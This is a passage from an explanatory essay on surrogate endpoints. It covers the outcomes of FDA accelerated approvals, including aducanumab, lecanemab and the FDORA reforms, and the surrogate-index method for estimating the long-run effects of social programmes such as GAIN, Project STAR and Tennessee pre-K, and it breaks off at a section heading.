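To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Its effect on the marker must also make a benefit "reasonably likely". Neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely that is, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

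When the FDA grants approval, it agrees with the company on a confirmatory trial and on dates for the trial's main stages, and it publishes those dates. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug and can start formal proceedings if the company refuses. Each approval covers a particular use, such as one stage of one cancer, so the FDA can remove that use and leave the drug on sale for others.

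The trial that supports a drug's approval is usually small and short. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined 32 uses approved between 2009 and 2018. The trials that supported approval had a median of 164 patients and lasted a median of 10 months, while the confirmatory trials had a median of 520 patients.

### What happened to 278 approvals

Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, traced every accelerated approval from the first 30 years and concluded that the programme has largely succeeded. All four work for Amgen, which makes tarlatamab.

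| Approved in | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided at end of 2021 | Median years to conversion | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| All | 278 | 139 | 32 | 107 | 3.2 | |

Exactly half of the approvals had converted, but the figure is low mainly because most of the recent ones were still undecided. Of the 111 approvals from the first two decades, 79 percent had converted and 16 percent had ended in withdrawal. The other five were still undecided after at least ten years.

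The apparent speed-up in the last decade is partly an artifact of short follow-up. A drug approved in 2020 was counted only if the FDA settled its case within two years, so both medians leave out the slow cases. Longer follow-up of cancer drugs gives a fairer picture. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer uses approved up to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval after a median of 3.1 years, companies or the agency had withdrawn 31 after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still open. Withdrawals made up 23 percent of the settled cases.

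The number of trials counted as late depends on whether one uses the original or the revised deadlines. Of the 30 approvals that had waited longer than the 3.2-year median, Beakes-Read and colleagues classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only because the FDA had revised their dates. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used the original dates. Of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date, and four had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 approvals.

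Some delays are harmless. In four of the cancer cases that Beakes-Read and colleagues examined, the trial took longer to collect enough events because patients' tumours were progressing more slowly than expected. But a company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of these trials, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as HCPLive reports.

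Required follow-up studies can also lag for drugs approved outside the accelerated pathway. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker run a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that by late 2025 the study had enrolled 21.

### What the FDA accepted as confirmation

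Many conversions rest on another marker, or on the same marker in a larger trial, so the 79 percent conversion rate is higher than the share of drugs shown to help patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converted palbociclib's approval, for example, because the drug also delayed progression in a second trial. The survival result came years later and did not show a benefit.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed cancer drugs granted accelerated approval from 2013 onwards. The 46 uses approved by the end of 2017 had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown better survival or quality of life for 20 of them (43 percent) and neither for 19, while 7 had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least 9 of the converted uses had no demonstrated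 benefit of either kind.

They also looked at the evidence for each of the 48 conversions among all cancer uses approved between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen were based on survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on tumour response. One drug converted even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

The pattern is similar outside cancer. Craven (2025) describes a study of 50 non-cancer products, a quarter of them vaccines, that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2024. The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, and 10 of those conversions relied on surrogates. In 7 of the 19, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the original trial. Repeating a measurement in more patients can show that the first result was not a fluke, but it provides no new evidence about whether the marker predicts benefit.

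In 30 of the 48 cancer conversions, the regular approval was for a different use from the original, often an earlier stage of treatment. Running the confirmatory trial in other patients makes recruitment easier and can bring a good drug to more people. But if the trial fails, doctors learn little about the patients for whom the FDA first approved the drug, and if it succeeds, they have to assume that those patients benefit too.

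Conversion to regular approval also makes it harder for the FDA to ensure that further trials finish on time and to withdraw the drug, Cliff says in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. Once a drug has regular approval based on a marker, its maker risks a great deal by running a survival trial and gains little.

### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval went to aducanumab, an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two trials of the same design in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis indicated that neither was likely to succeed. Data that arrived afterwards changed the result of one trial, in which patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on placebo. In the other trial, patients on the high dose declined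 2 percent faster than those on placebo.

The drug removed a good deal of plaque in both trials, so the second was direct evidence that plaque could shrink without the disease slowing. Biogen said the second trial failed because too few patients had received the full dose for long enough. This may be right, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results, and only a new trial could have tested it.

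*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), based on an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, reports that between July 2019 and July 2020, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges about the data. They then wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers, although the agency's own statisticians disagreed with the favourable reading of the trials. In November 2020, none of the advisers voted in favour of approval.

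Until then, the FDA had been considering regular approval, which would have required evidence that the drug slowed patients' decline. On 7 April 2021, a council of senior FDA experts also gave an unfavourable opinion. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead, using plaque as the marker, and it approved the drug on 7 June.

Accelerated approval exists for drugs whose effect on patients is still unknown. Two large trials of aducanumab had already measured that effect and produced conflicting results. Despite these results, the FDA used the surrogate marker to approve the drug.

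The agency approved the drug for "people with Alzheimer's disease" in general, which made the possible error larger because the trials had enrolled only patients with mild dementia or milder impairment. Some Biogen staff worried that such a broad approval would damage the company's credibility, but the company accepted it and asked for a narrower one only after public criticism. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and had calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year. About a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

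Insurers did more than the FDA to limit the damage. In 2022 Medicare, which covers most Alzheimer's patients in the US, limited coverage of antibodies approved solely for reducing plaque to patients in randomised trials. Few people took aducanumab. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* links the episode to the resignation of Biogen's chief executive. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial. The FDA never had to decide whether to withdraw its approval, and nobody has established whether aducanumab works.

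The inspector general's 2025 review suggests that few approvals went this way. Staff examined 24 of the 278, including 10 that had drawn criticism in interviews and 14 chosen at random. They had concerns about the process in three cases: aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved all three despite objections from its reviewers, its advisers or both.

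### Lecanemab

Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai had a second antibody, lecanemab, which also removes plaque. BioPharma Dive notes that the congressional report on aducanumab appeared days before the FDA's deadline for deciding on lecanemab. In January 2023 the agency granted lecanemab accelerated approval based on the same marker.

Lecanemab's confirmatory trial had already finished when the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in January 2023. The trial randomised 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease, and lecanemab cleared most of the amyloid plaque in those who received it. Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for patients on placebo. The difference of 0.45 points (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) amounts to 27 percent slower decline. The FDA's advisers voted unanimously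 that the trial confirmed a benefit, and the agency converted the accelerated approval to a traditional one in July 2023.

The result makes plaque look like a better marker than it did in 2021, because clearing plaque with lecanemab went with slower decline. But it also shows how far the marker can overstate the benefit, since removing most of the plaque slowed the disease by only about a quarter. Doctors disagree about whether a patient or family would notice the difference of 0.45 points. About one patient in eight on lecanemab had brain swelling. The result is only indirect evidence about aducanumab, because the two antibodies bind to different forms of amyloid.

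### Withdrawing a drug that fails

Even after a confirmatory trial finds an error, withdrawal can take years. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* describes a study of four withdrawn cancer uses. The first negative result came 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed 1 to 47 months later.

Companies usually withdraw a drug when the FDA asks. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three that fought the decision. Genentech's appeal kept Avastin approved for breast cancer for 11 months after the FDA proposed to remove that use. A trial of 1,708 women found in 2019 that Makena did not reduce premature births, but its makers resisted withdrawal for 30 months, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

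The FDA began pressing harder before Congress changed the law. In April 2021 it asked its cancer advisers to review six uses whose confirmatory trials had failed. Later that year companies gave up four uses with failed trials, including some of those six. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the agency withdrew 6 cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months instead of every year. The law also created a council inside the FDA to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent. By 2025 the agency had issued guidance that a trial counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients,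 is making progress and has a realistic completion date. The drug's label must now describe the uncertainty about its benefit. For cancer drugs in general, as for myeloma, the FDA prefers randomised trials and allows a single trial to support both accelerated and regular approval.

There was good reason to require confirmatory trials to start early. In a study reported by Healio, Tibau Martorell and colleagues examined 102 cancer uses that the FDA had converted from accelerated to regular approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval, and 5.59 years when it was not. Drugs that prolonged survival also converted sooner than the others (2.15 years against 3.7), and Tibau Martorell suggests that doctors treat a long delay as a warning sign. The study included only drugs that eventually converted, so it can't measure how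 often delayed drugs fail. Companies may also start trials earlier for drugs they have more confidence in, which would explain some of the difference.

The faster withdrawal procedure has had one clear test, with Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. In its confirmatory trial, Pepaxto delayed progression of the disease, but patients on it lived a median of 19.8 months, compared with 25.0 months for patients on another drug. The difference in survival could have been due to chance. Pepaxto's maker contested the withdrawal, and the FDA completed it in seven months.

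FDORA has had less effect on decisions that depend on the FDA's judgement. In 2023 the agency granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that costs $3.2 million per patient. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA still converted the approval to a full one for patients who could walk, citing improvements in secondary measures such as the time it took to stand up. It also extended accelerated approval to patients who could not walk. Several patients later died of liver failure. The agency demanded that the company stop shipping the drug, then allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk.

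The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the new council. The FDA disagreed, and OIG closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any action on it.

The new rules are harder to apply to very rare diseases. In September 2025, the FDA approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome based on the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee. Fewer than 150 people in the US are living with the disease. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so the trial could not be under way before then. The FDA let the company begin enrolling patients in 2026.

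Older approvals can also remain unconfirmed for years. Eteplirsen reached the market in 2016 after raising a muscle protein to less than 1 percent of normal, although key FDA staff thought at least 10 percent was necessary. Ten years later, its maker still sells it without the confirmatory result. Lurbinectedin kept its approval for an unconfirmed use for more than six years, until September 2026.

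### What early approval gained

Imatinib is the strongest example in favour of accelerated approval. It treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that used to kill most patients within several years. The FDA approved it in 2001 because the cancerous cells largely disappeared from patients' blood and bone marrow, and converted this to full approval two years later based on progression-free survival. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* points out that no trial of imatinib was designed to detect a survival benefit, so it would fail the test that critics apply to other drugs.

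A large trial compared imatinib with the older treatment, interferon. After ten years, 83 percent of patients assigned to imatinib and 79 percent of those assigned to interferon were alive. This small difference understates imatinib's benefit, because about two-thirds of the interferon group had switched to imatinib. Patients treated before imatinib was available had done far worse.

BioCentury argues more broadly that failing to confirm a drug's benefit does not disprove it. A trial can fail because patients cross over to the new drug, too few enrol, or it tests a different stage of the disease. In slow cancers, a survival trial may take ten years. The argument is a fair objection to headlines that called half of accelerated approvals useless. Some of the 19 drugs without a demonstrated benefit in the audit by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff may well help patients.

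The argument is less useful to a doctor who has to choose a treatment, because the same evidence is consistent with some of the drugs being useless or harmful. BioCentury cites myeloma, where survival after diagnosis has risen from about two years to ten while the FDA approved 17 drugs, nearly all on markers. Some of those drugs must have contributed. But Pepaxto was also a myeloma drug approved on a marker, and the overall improvement in survival could not have shown that it was one of the poor ones. Imatinib's effect was so large that comparison with earlier patients was enough to show that it worked, but few drugs have effects that large.

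Two groups have tried to count the years of life that early access added. One of them, Kaltenboeck and colleagues, estimated 263,000 from a model of 69 cancer treatments between 2006 and 2022, described in Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*. Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the work. Under different assumptions the total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000, according to AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*. Even BioCentury, which defends the pathway, calls the number "far from firm" in *Quantifying impact of accelerated approval on life extension* (2024), though it thinks the true figure is higher.

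Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, built a separate model for Medicare patients. They estimated that 178,708 people received drugs for 90 cancer uses before the FDA had settled whether the drugs worked, and that these people gained 76,164 years of life in total, or about five months each. The industry-funded estimate implied three and a half months each.

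Nivolumab for melanoma and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer accounted for 68 percent of the total gain. The model estimated no gain for 41 of the 90 uses and a loss for four. Seventeen percent of the patients took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. For breast cancer drugs, it cost $4.5 million per year of life gained.

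Naci and colleagues counted every patient treated between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, so the estimated benefit of approving a good drug early grows the longer its confirmatory trial takes. Without accelerated approval, a company could not have sold the drug until the trial ended, and would probably have finished the trial sooner. Merck's estimate that accelerated approval brought pembrolizumab to patients about three years earlier may be too high for the same reason. Naci and colleagues' estimate could also be too low, because their model counted no benefit from drugs without survival data, and some small companies might never have developed their drugs if they had needed to wait for regular approval.

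Both estimates still suggest that the pathway did a lot of good. This is compatible with the finding that fewer than half of the cancer approvals had a demonstrated benefit, because a few very effective drugs can outweigh many that do little. The FDA couldn't tell in advance exactly which drugs would be very effective, although the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed said a large effect on the marker was a good sign.

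### Regular approvals on surrogates

These records cover only drugs whose makers had to confirm the benefit. The FDA also grants regular approval based on surrogates, without that requirement. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a July 2026 *JAMA* study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues, who examined 385 approvals of drugs for solid tumours in adults from 2006 to 2025. Just over a quarter were accelerated, and most approvals based on surrogates were regular.

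The evidence behind the approvals also changed over those twenty years. Survival was the main endpoint for 40 percent of approvals in 2006–2010 and 18.7 percent in 2021–2025. The share with tumour response as the main endpoint rose from 10 percent to 42.6 percent, and the share based on trials without a comparison group rose from 12.9 percent to 37.2 percent. Shkabari and colleagues argue that granting regular approval on such evidence removes the safeguard of a confirmatory trial.

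Some of these regular approvals are reasonable. Disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery predicts overall survival well, and a drug that delays painful symptoms may be worth having even if it does not lengthen life. But tumour response, the marker whose use has grown most, usually predicts overall survival less well than progression-free survival does.

Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, looked for later survival evidence on 392 cancer approvals of both kinds from 2006 to 2023. Only 87 were originally based on survival. Researchers later tested another 147 for a survival benefit and found one in 38 of them. As with imatinib, some of the drugs in the other 109 approvals may prolong life in ways their trials could not detect. Another 130 approvals had no survival test, and companies had no general obligation to run one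 unless the approval was accelerated.

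## Long follow-ups of social programmes

Sponsors of preschools and job-training schemes don't have to check whether a good early result led to better long-term outcomes, because no agency licenses these programmes the way the FDA licenses drugs. A few researchers have checked anyway, and some of the late results were very different from the early ones. Economists have also developed a way to learn more from early results while they wait, by combining several markers into a surrogate index.

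### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that is too recent to have final outcomes but has recorded each person's treatment and early markers. The second is older data on different people, which must include the same markers and the final outcome but not the treatment.

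Researchers first use the older data to predict the outcome Y from the markers S and background characteristics X, such as age and schooling. The index is the predicted outcome:

h(s, x) = E(Y | S = s, X = x)

They then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment and compare the two groups:

estimated long-run effect = average h(S, X) in the treatment group − average h(S, X) in the control group

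Suppose that in the older data each extra point on a reading test is associated with $60 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra point in maths with $100 more. If a new programme raises reading scores by 3 points and maths scores by 2, its estimated effect on earnings is 3 × $60 + 2 × $100 = $380 a year. Without the index, an evaluator would have to guess how much weight to give each gain.

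The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. The first is that the two groups in the new experiment differ only in their treatment, after adjusting for X. Random assignment ensures this. Without it, parents who seek out a preschool place may also read to their children more, and those children would score higher even if the preschool taught them nothing.

The second assumption is surrogacy, which is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to several markers instead of one. Among people with the same markers and background, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. Several markers are more likely than one to meet this condition, because if a programme works partly by improving social skills, a measure of behaviour may capture an effect that a maths test misses.

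Surrogacy can still fail. The economist David McKenzie gives an example in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Suppose that 30 of every 100 women always work, 50 never work, and 20 work only while the subsidy lasts. In past records, the women who worked at 23 were also working at 30, so employment at 23 looks like an excellent predictor of employment at 30. The subsidy raises employment at 23 from 30 to 50 percent, and the index predicts the same 20-point rise at 30. But the extra 20 women stop working when the subsidy ends, so the long-run effect is zero.

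The third assumption, comparability, is that the markers predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. McKenzie would worry about an evaluation of job training in Guatemala that used Mexican records to link early and later employment. Comparability can also fail within one country. If schools used to give extra teaching to pupils who did well early on, the link between early scores and later outcomes in the older data will include the benefits of that teaching. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that an index built on such data will exaggerate the effect of a new programme.

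Researchers cannot test surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the final outcome for the same people. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) calculates the range of long-run effects that remain possible if surrogacy fails, but it still assumes comparability. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with unmeasured confounders by using other variables as proxies for them, which requires suitable proxies. Technology companies also use the index, and *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on their experience, concludes that validating an index requires at least some long experiments.

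### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a completed experiment. In the late 1980s, California's Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) programme offered welfare recipients help finding work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and employment records covered the next 36 quarters, or nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

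Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results to see whether they could have learned this sooner. They built the index from data on 13,725 people at three other sites (Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego), ignoring who had received the programme there. The markers were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Index estimate of the nine-year effect (points) |
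|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimate was 6.1 points, very close to the true figure. Assuming that the early effect would continue would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, nearly double the actual effect. The index was more accurate because it accounted for how often people at the other sites who found work early lost it again. Its standard error was only 0.6, because it excludes variation in later employment that is unrelated to the markers. For quarterly earnings, the index estimate was $239 and the actual effect was $249.

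The test is a little easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters that served as markers, and these account for about 30 percent of the total effect. But the index was also close for the other 30 quarters alone. It predicted that the programme would raise employment by an average of about 5 points in those quarters, and by subtraction the actual effect was 5.3 points.

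Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions because they had the full data. With six quarters of markers, surrogacy looked reasonable, because people in the programme and the control group who had the same early record went on to work about equally often. Comparability failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A gap that is the same for everyone lowers the treatment and control averages equally and does not change the difference between them, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. If the gap had been much larger for people with good early records, the index would have been wrong.

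An evaluator in 1990 could not have run these checks. The six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points without the surrogacy assumption, and from −7.6 to 19.4 points without the comparability assumption. The evaluator also would not have known that six quarters were enough, since the estimate was 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library recording which markers have predicted which long-run effects. If six quarters of work history proved enough to predict the long-run effects of many different training programmes, evaluators of the next one could use them with more confidence. The California test would be one entry in the library. It was a favourable case because the sites shared a state, a decade and a type of client, and the markers were early measurements of the outcome itself.

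### Nine trials in poorer countries

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years. The programmes included cash grants to tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, deworming pills for Kenyan schoolchildren and payments to Mexican families. For each outcome, they first calculated the actual long-run effect. They then hid the long-run outcomes, trained an index on the trial's control group, applied it to both groups and compared the resulting estimate with the actual effect.

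The index usually underestimated the effects. The actual effects averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index was about 0.05 too low, so it predicted roughly half of the benefit. Bernard and colleagues tried five prediction methods, each with and without background characteristics, and all ten versions were too low on average, by between 0.049 and 0.069. With only nine trials, the size of the shortfall is uncertain, and for some methods it could be due to chance.

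The test was easy in one respect, because the training and prediction data came from the same trial, which made comparability much less of a concern than it would be in practice. The shortfall most likely arose because the trials did not measure everything through which the programmes worked. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income through social skills as well as schooling, and an index that includes only schooling would miss part of the gain. Bernard and colleagues also blame the prediction step, because predicted outcomes cluster much more closely around the average than real ones. This explanation is less convincing, since even a perfect index would leave out luck and so vary less than real outcomes.

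They suggest treating the index as a lower bound on a programme's benefit. That may be reasonable for an average over many programmes, but it is risky for a single one because the errors varied a good deal. If the errors are normally distributed with the spread they report for their preferred method, the index will overstate the benefit in nearly three cases out of ten.

Their preferred method chose markers that predicted either the outcome or who had received the treatment. It often picked an earlier measurement of the outcome, such as income after four years to predict income after nine, or a step that people must complete before they can reach the outcome. For university enrolment in Colombia, it picked enrolment in secondary school and sitting the school-leaving exam. In trials that tested several treatments, it tended to pick the same markers for each.

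Indexes that predicted individuals' outcomes accurately were no less biased than those that predicted poorly, so here too, good prognostic markers were not necessarily good surrogates. Adding markers also reduced the bias less than it should in theory. The estimate was too low by 0.049 when the index included every available marker, and by 0.059 when it used only the single best predictor.

In Uganda, four-year income was chosen as the marker for nine-year income. Young people who had received cash grants to start a trade were well ahead of the control group after two and four years, but by the ninth year the control group had caught up. An index based on four-year income would tend to overstate the lasting benefit. In India, by contrast, a programme gave very poor households livestock or other assets, along with training, and its effects grew for seven years, partly because families moved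 into better-paid work.

Psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan reduced depression by 39 percentage points after one year but by only 5 points after seven. Yet after seven years the treated women had more control over money and invested more time and money in their children. An evaluator who tracked only depression would have thought that most of the benefit had gone.

### Project STAR

Several American experiments have followed children long enough to see similar changes. In Project STAR, which began in Tennessee in 1985, researchers randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes of about 15 or about 22 pupils from kindergarten to third grade. Pupils in the small classes scored roughly five percentile points higher at the end of kindergarten, but most of that advantage had disappeared by eighth grade.

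Raj Chetty and other economists later linked the pupils' records to tax data. At age 20, pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college, compared with an average of 26.4 percent. The economists' estimate of the effect on earnings at age 27 was too imprecise to show whether there was one. The evidence that class quality affected earnings was clearer. Pupils had been randomly assigned to classes, so the economists could compare those whose classmates scored well at the end of the year with those whose classmates scored badly. Those with higher-scoring classmates earned more as adults, although their own test-score advantage had faded by eighth grade.

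The better classes had a more lasting effect on behaviour. Teachers in later grades rated pupils from these classes higher on qualities such as effort and initiative. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, such non-cognitive skills explained more of the gain in earnings than test scores did.

An evaluator who checked test scores in eighth grade would have concluded that the gains from a good kindergarten class were temporary. Scores at the end of kindergarten were a better guide to adult earnings, even though they were measured eight years earlier. A marker closer in time to the outcome is therefore not always more reliable.

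### Tennessee pre-kindergarten

Tennessee later ran a preschool programme for four-year-olds from low-income families, and its early gains turned into losses. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children who applied in 2009 and 2010 to sites that had more applicants than places and offered places at random. Among the children who did not attend and whose parents were interviewed, 63 percent stayed at home with a parent, relative or other carer, and most of the rest went to another preschool or childcare centre.

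At the end of the preschool year, children who had attended were clearly ahead of the control group, especially in early literacy. By the end of kindergarten most of the advantage had gone. By third grade they scored lower than the control group in maths and science. By sixth grade the gaps had widened, and they scored lower in reading too. They also broke more school rules, and 11.7 percent had special education plans, compared with 8.4 percent of the control group. The two groups were about equally likely to have repeated a year.

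The short-run and long-run effects point in opposite directions, and this sign reversal is hard to dismiss as a flaw in the study. The early tests covered only the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to them, but the sixth-grade results for those children were similar to the results for the whole group. About 10 percent of the children had no state records by sixth grade, but the test results barely changed when the researchers filled in estimates for the missing scores. The special education finding is less secure, because it shrank and became statistically insignificant when they filled in estimates for the missing data. Most preschool classes were in elementary schools, so staff also had an extra year to notice children who needed help.

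Sixth-grade test scores are still early markers, however. The programme's supporters hoped it would improve children's lives well beyond school, and the children in the study are only now in their early twenties. Project STAR suggests that low test scores in mid-childhood need not mean lower earnings later. But in Project STAR the gains in behaviour lasted, whereas children in the Tennessee programme had worse discipline and slightly worse attendance, so there is less reason to expect a recovery in adulthood.

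### Moving to Opportunity

In the mid-1990s, the US government offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in high-poverty housing projects in five cities. The experiment, called Moving to Opportunity, tested whether living in a less poor neighbourhood would improve their prospects. Follow-ups over the next 15 years found that parents who received the offer earned no more than parents in the control group, and that their children did about as well at reading and maths as children in the control group.

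*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) then used tax records to look at the children as adults. Those who had moved to a better neighbourhood before age 13 were more likely to have attended college and less likely to be single parents. In their mid-twenties they earned about 31 percent more than similar people in the control group. The effects were slightly negative for those who had moved as teenagers, perhaps because the move disrupted their schooling and friendships.

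The first data on adult earnings would also have been misleading, because the first children to reach working age had moved as teenagers, and the programme did not help them. The children who benefited had moved when they were younger, and they reached adulthood last. Early data on the final outcome can therefore mislead in the same way as a marker if the people whose outcomes arrive first differ from the rest.

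The result depends on dividing the children by age, which could have produced an apparent benefit by chance. But a separate study of families who moved had also found that each extra year of childhood in a better area was associated with better outcomes in adulthood. In the experiment, the effects were smaller for children who were older when they moved, as that finding would predict.

### Why test-score gains fade

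Almost all early-childhood programmes raise test scores at first, but almost all of the gains then shrink. The simplest explanation is that other children catch up. Preschools teach letters and counting, which everyone else learns in kindergarten within a year or so. This would explain why the scores converge, but not why the Tennessee preschool children fell behind.

Some researchers blame the schools that children attend after preschool. According to Chalkbeat's *Pre-K benefits faded in Tennessee* (2019), only 12 percent of the children in the Tennessee study went on to have a highly effective teacher in a high-quality school. Among these children, those who had attended preschool were still ahead in third grade. This comparison is reasonably fair because preschool did not change the quality of the schools children later attended, but it covers a small group. The control children attended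 equally mediocre schools, so this explanation alone also doesn't account for preschool children falling behind them.

One possible explanation is that the preschool year itself did some harm. Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs* reports that Dale Farran and Mark Lipsey, who led the Tennessee research, have wondered whether the teaching was too academic and put children off school. The order of events gives this some support, because teachers rated the preschool children's work skills as weaker than the control group's by the end of first grade, before the lower test scores appeared in second and third grade. But the experiment did not compare more and less academic preschools, so it cannot identify the cause.

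Others think the problem was specific to Tennessee. In The Hechinger Report's *Behind the findings of the Tennessee pre-K study that found negative effects*, Steve Barnett, director of the National Institute for Early Education Research, says it is inappropriate to generalise from Tennessee to other places. Low funding and quality are possible explanations. Programmes elsewhere look better. NASBE's *Universal Pre-K in Tulsa* reports that children who attended Tulsa's preschools were 12 percentage points more likely to enrol in college than those who did not. However, parents in Tulsa chose whether to send their children, and those who did may differ in other ways that help a child reach college.

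Durkin and colleagues reply that Tennessee met nine of the ten quality standards that Barnett's own institute used at the time. Its gains at the end of the preschool year also compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. If Tennessee's programme was worse than the others, neither the quality standards nor the early test scores revealed it, so other states would need better evidence than these to show that their programmes are different.

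Another possibility is that the benefits last but the tests stop measuring them, as seems to have happened in Project STAR. Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor children, provides some evidence for this. Durkin and colleagues describe a study that compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986, only some of whom had attended. The test-score gains faded, yet those who had attended did better as adults. When other researchers followed the same families for longer, the adult benefits were smaller, and the effects were mostly negative among children who attended more recently.

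Test scores that rise and then fall are consistent with all three explanations. Each can be partly true, and different ones may apply to different programmes, but they lead to different advice. If later schools fail to sustain the gains, a state should improve its elementary schools, whereas if the preschool teaching discourages children, it should change the preschools. If the benefits are hidden, it may not need to change anything.

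### Why long follow-ups are rare

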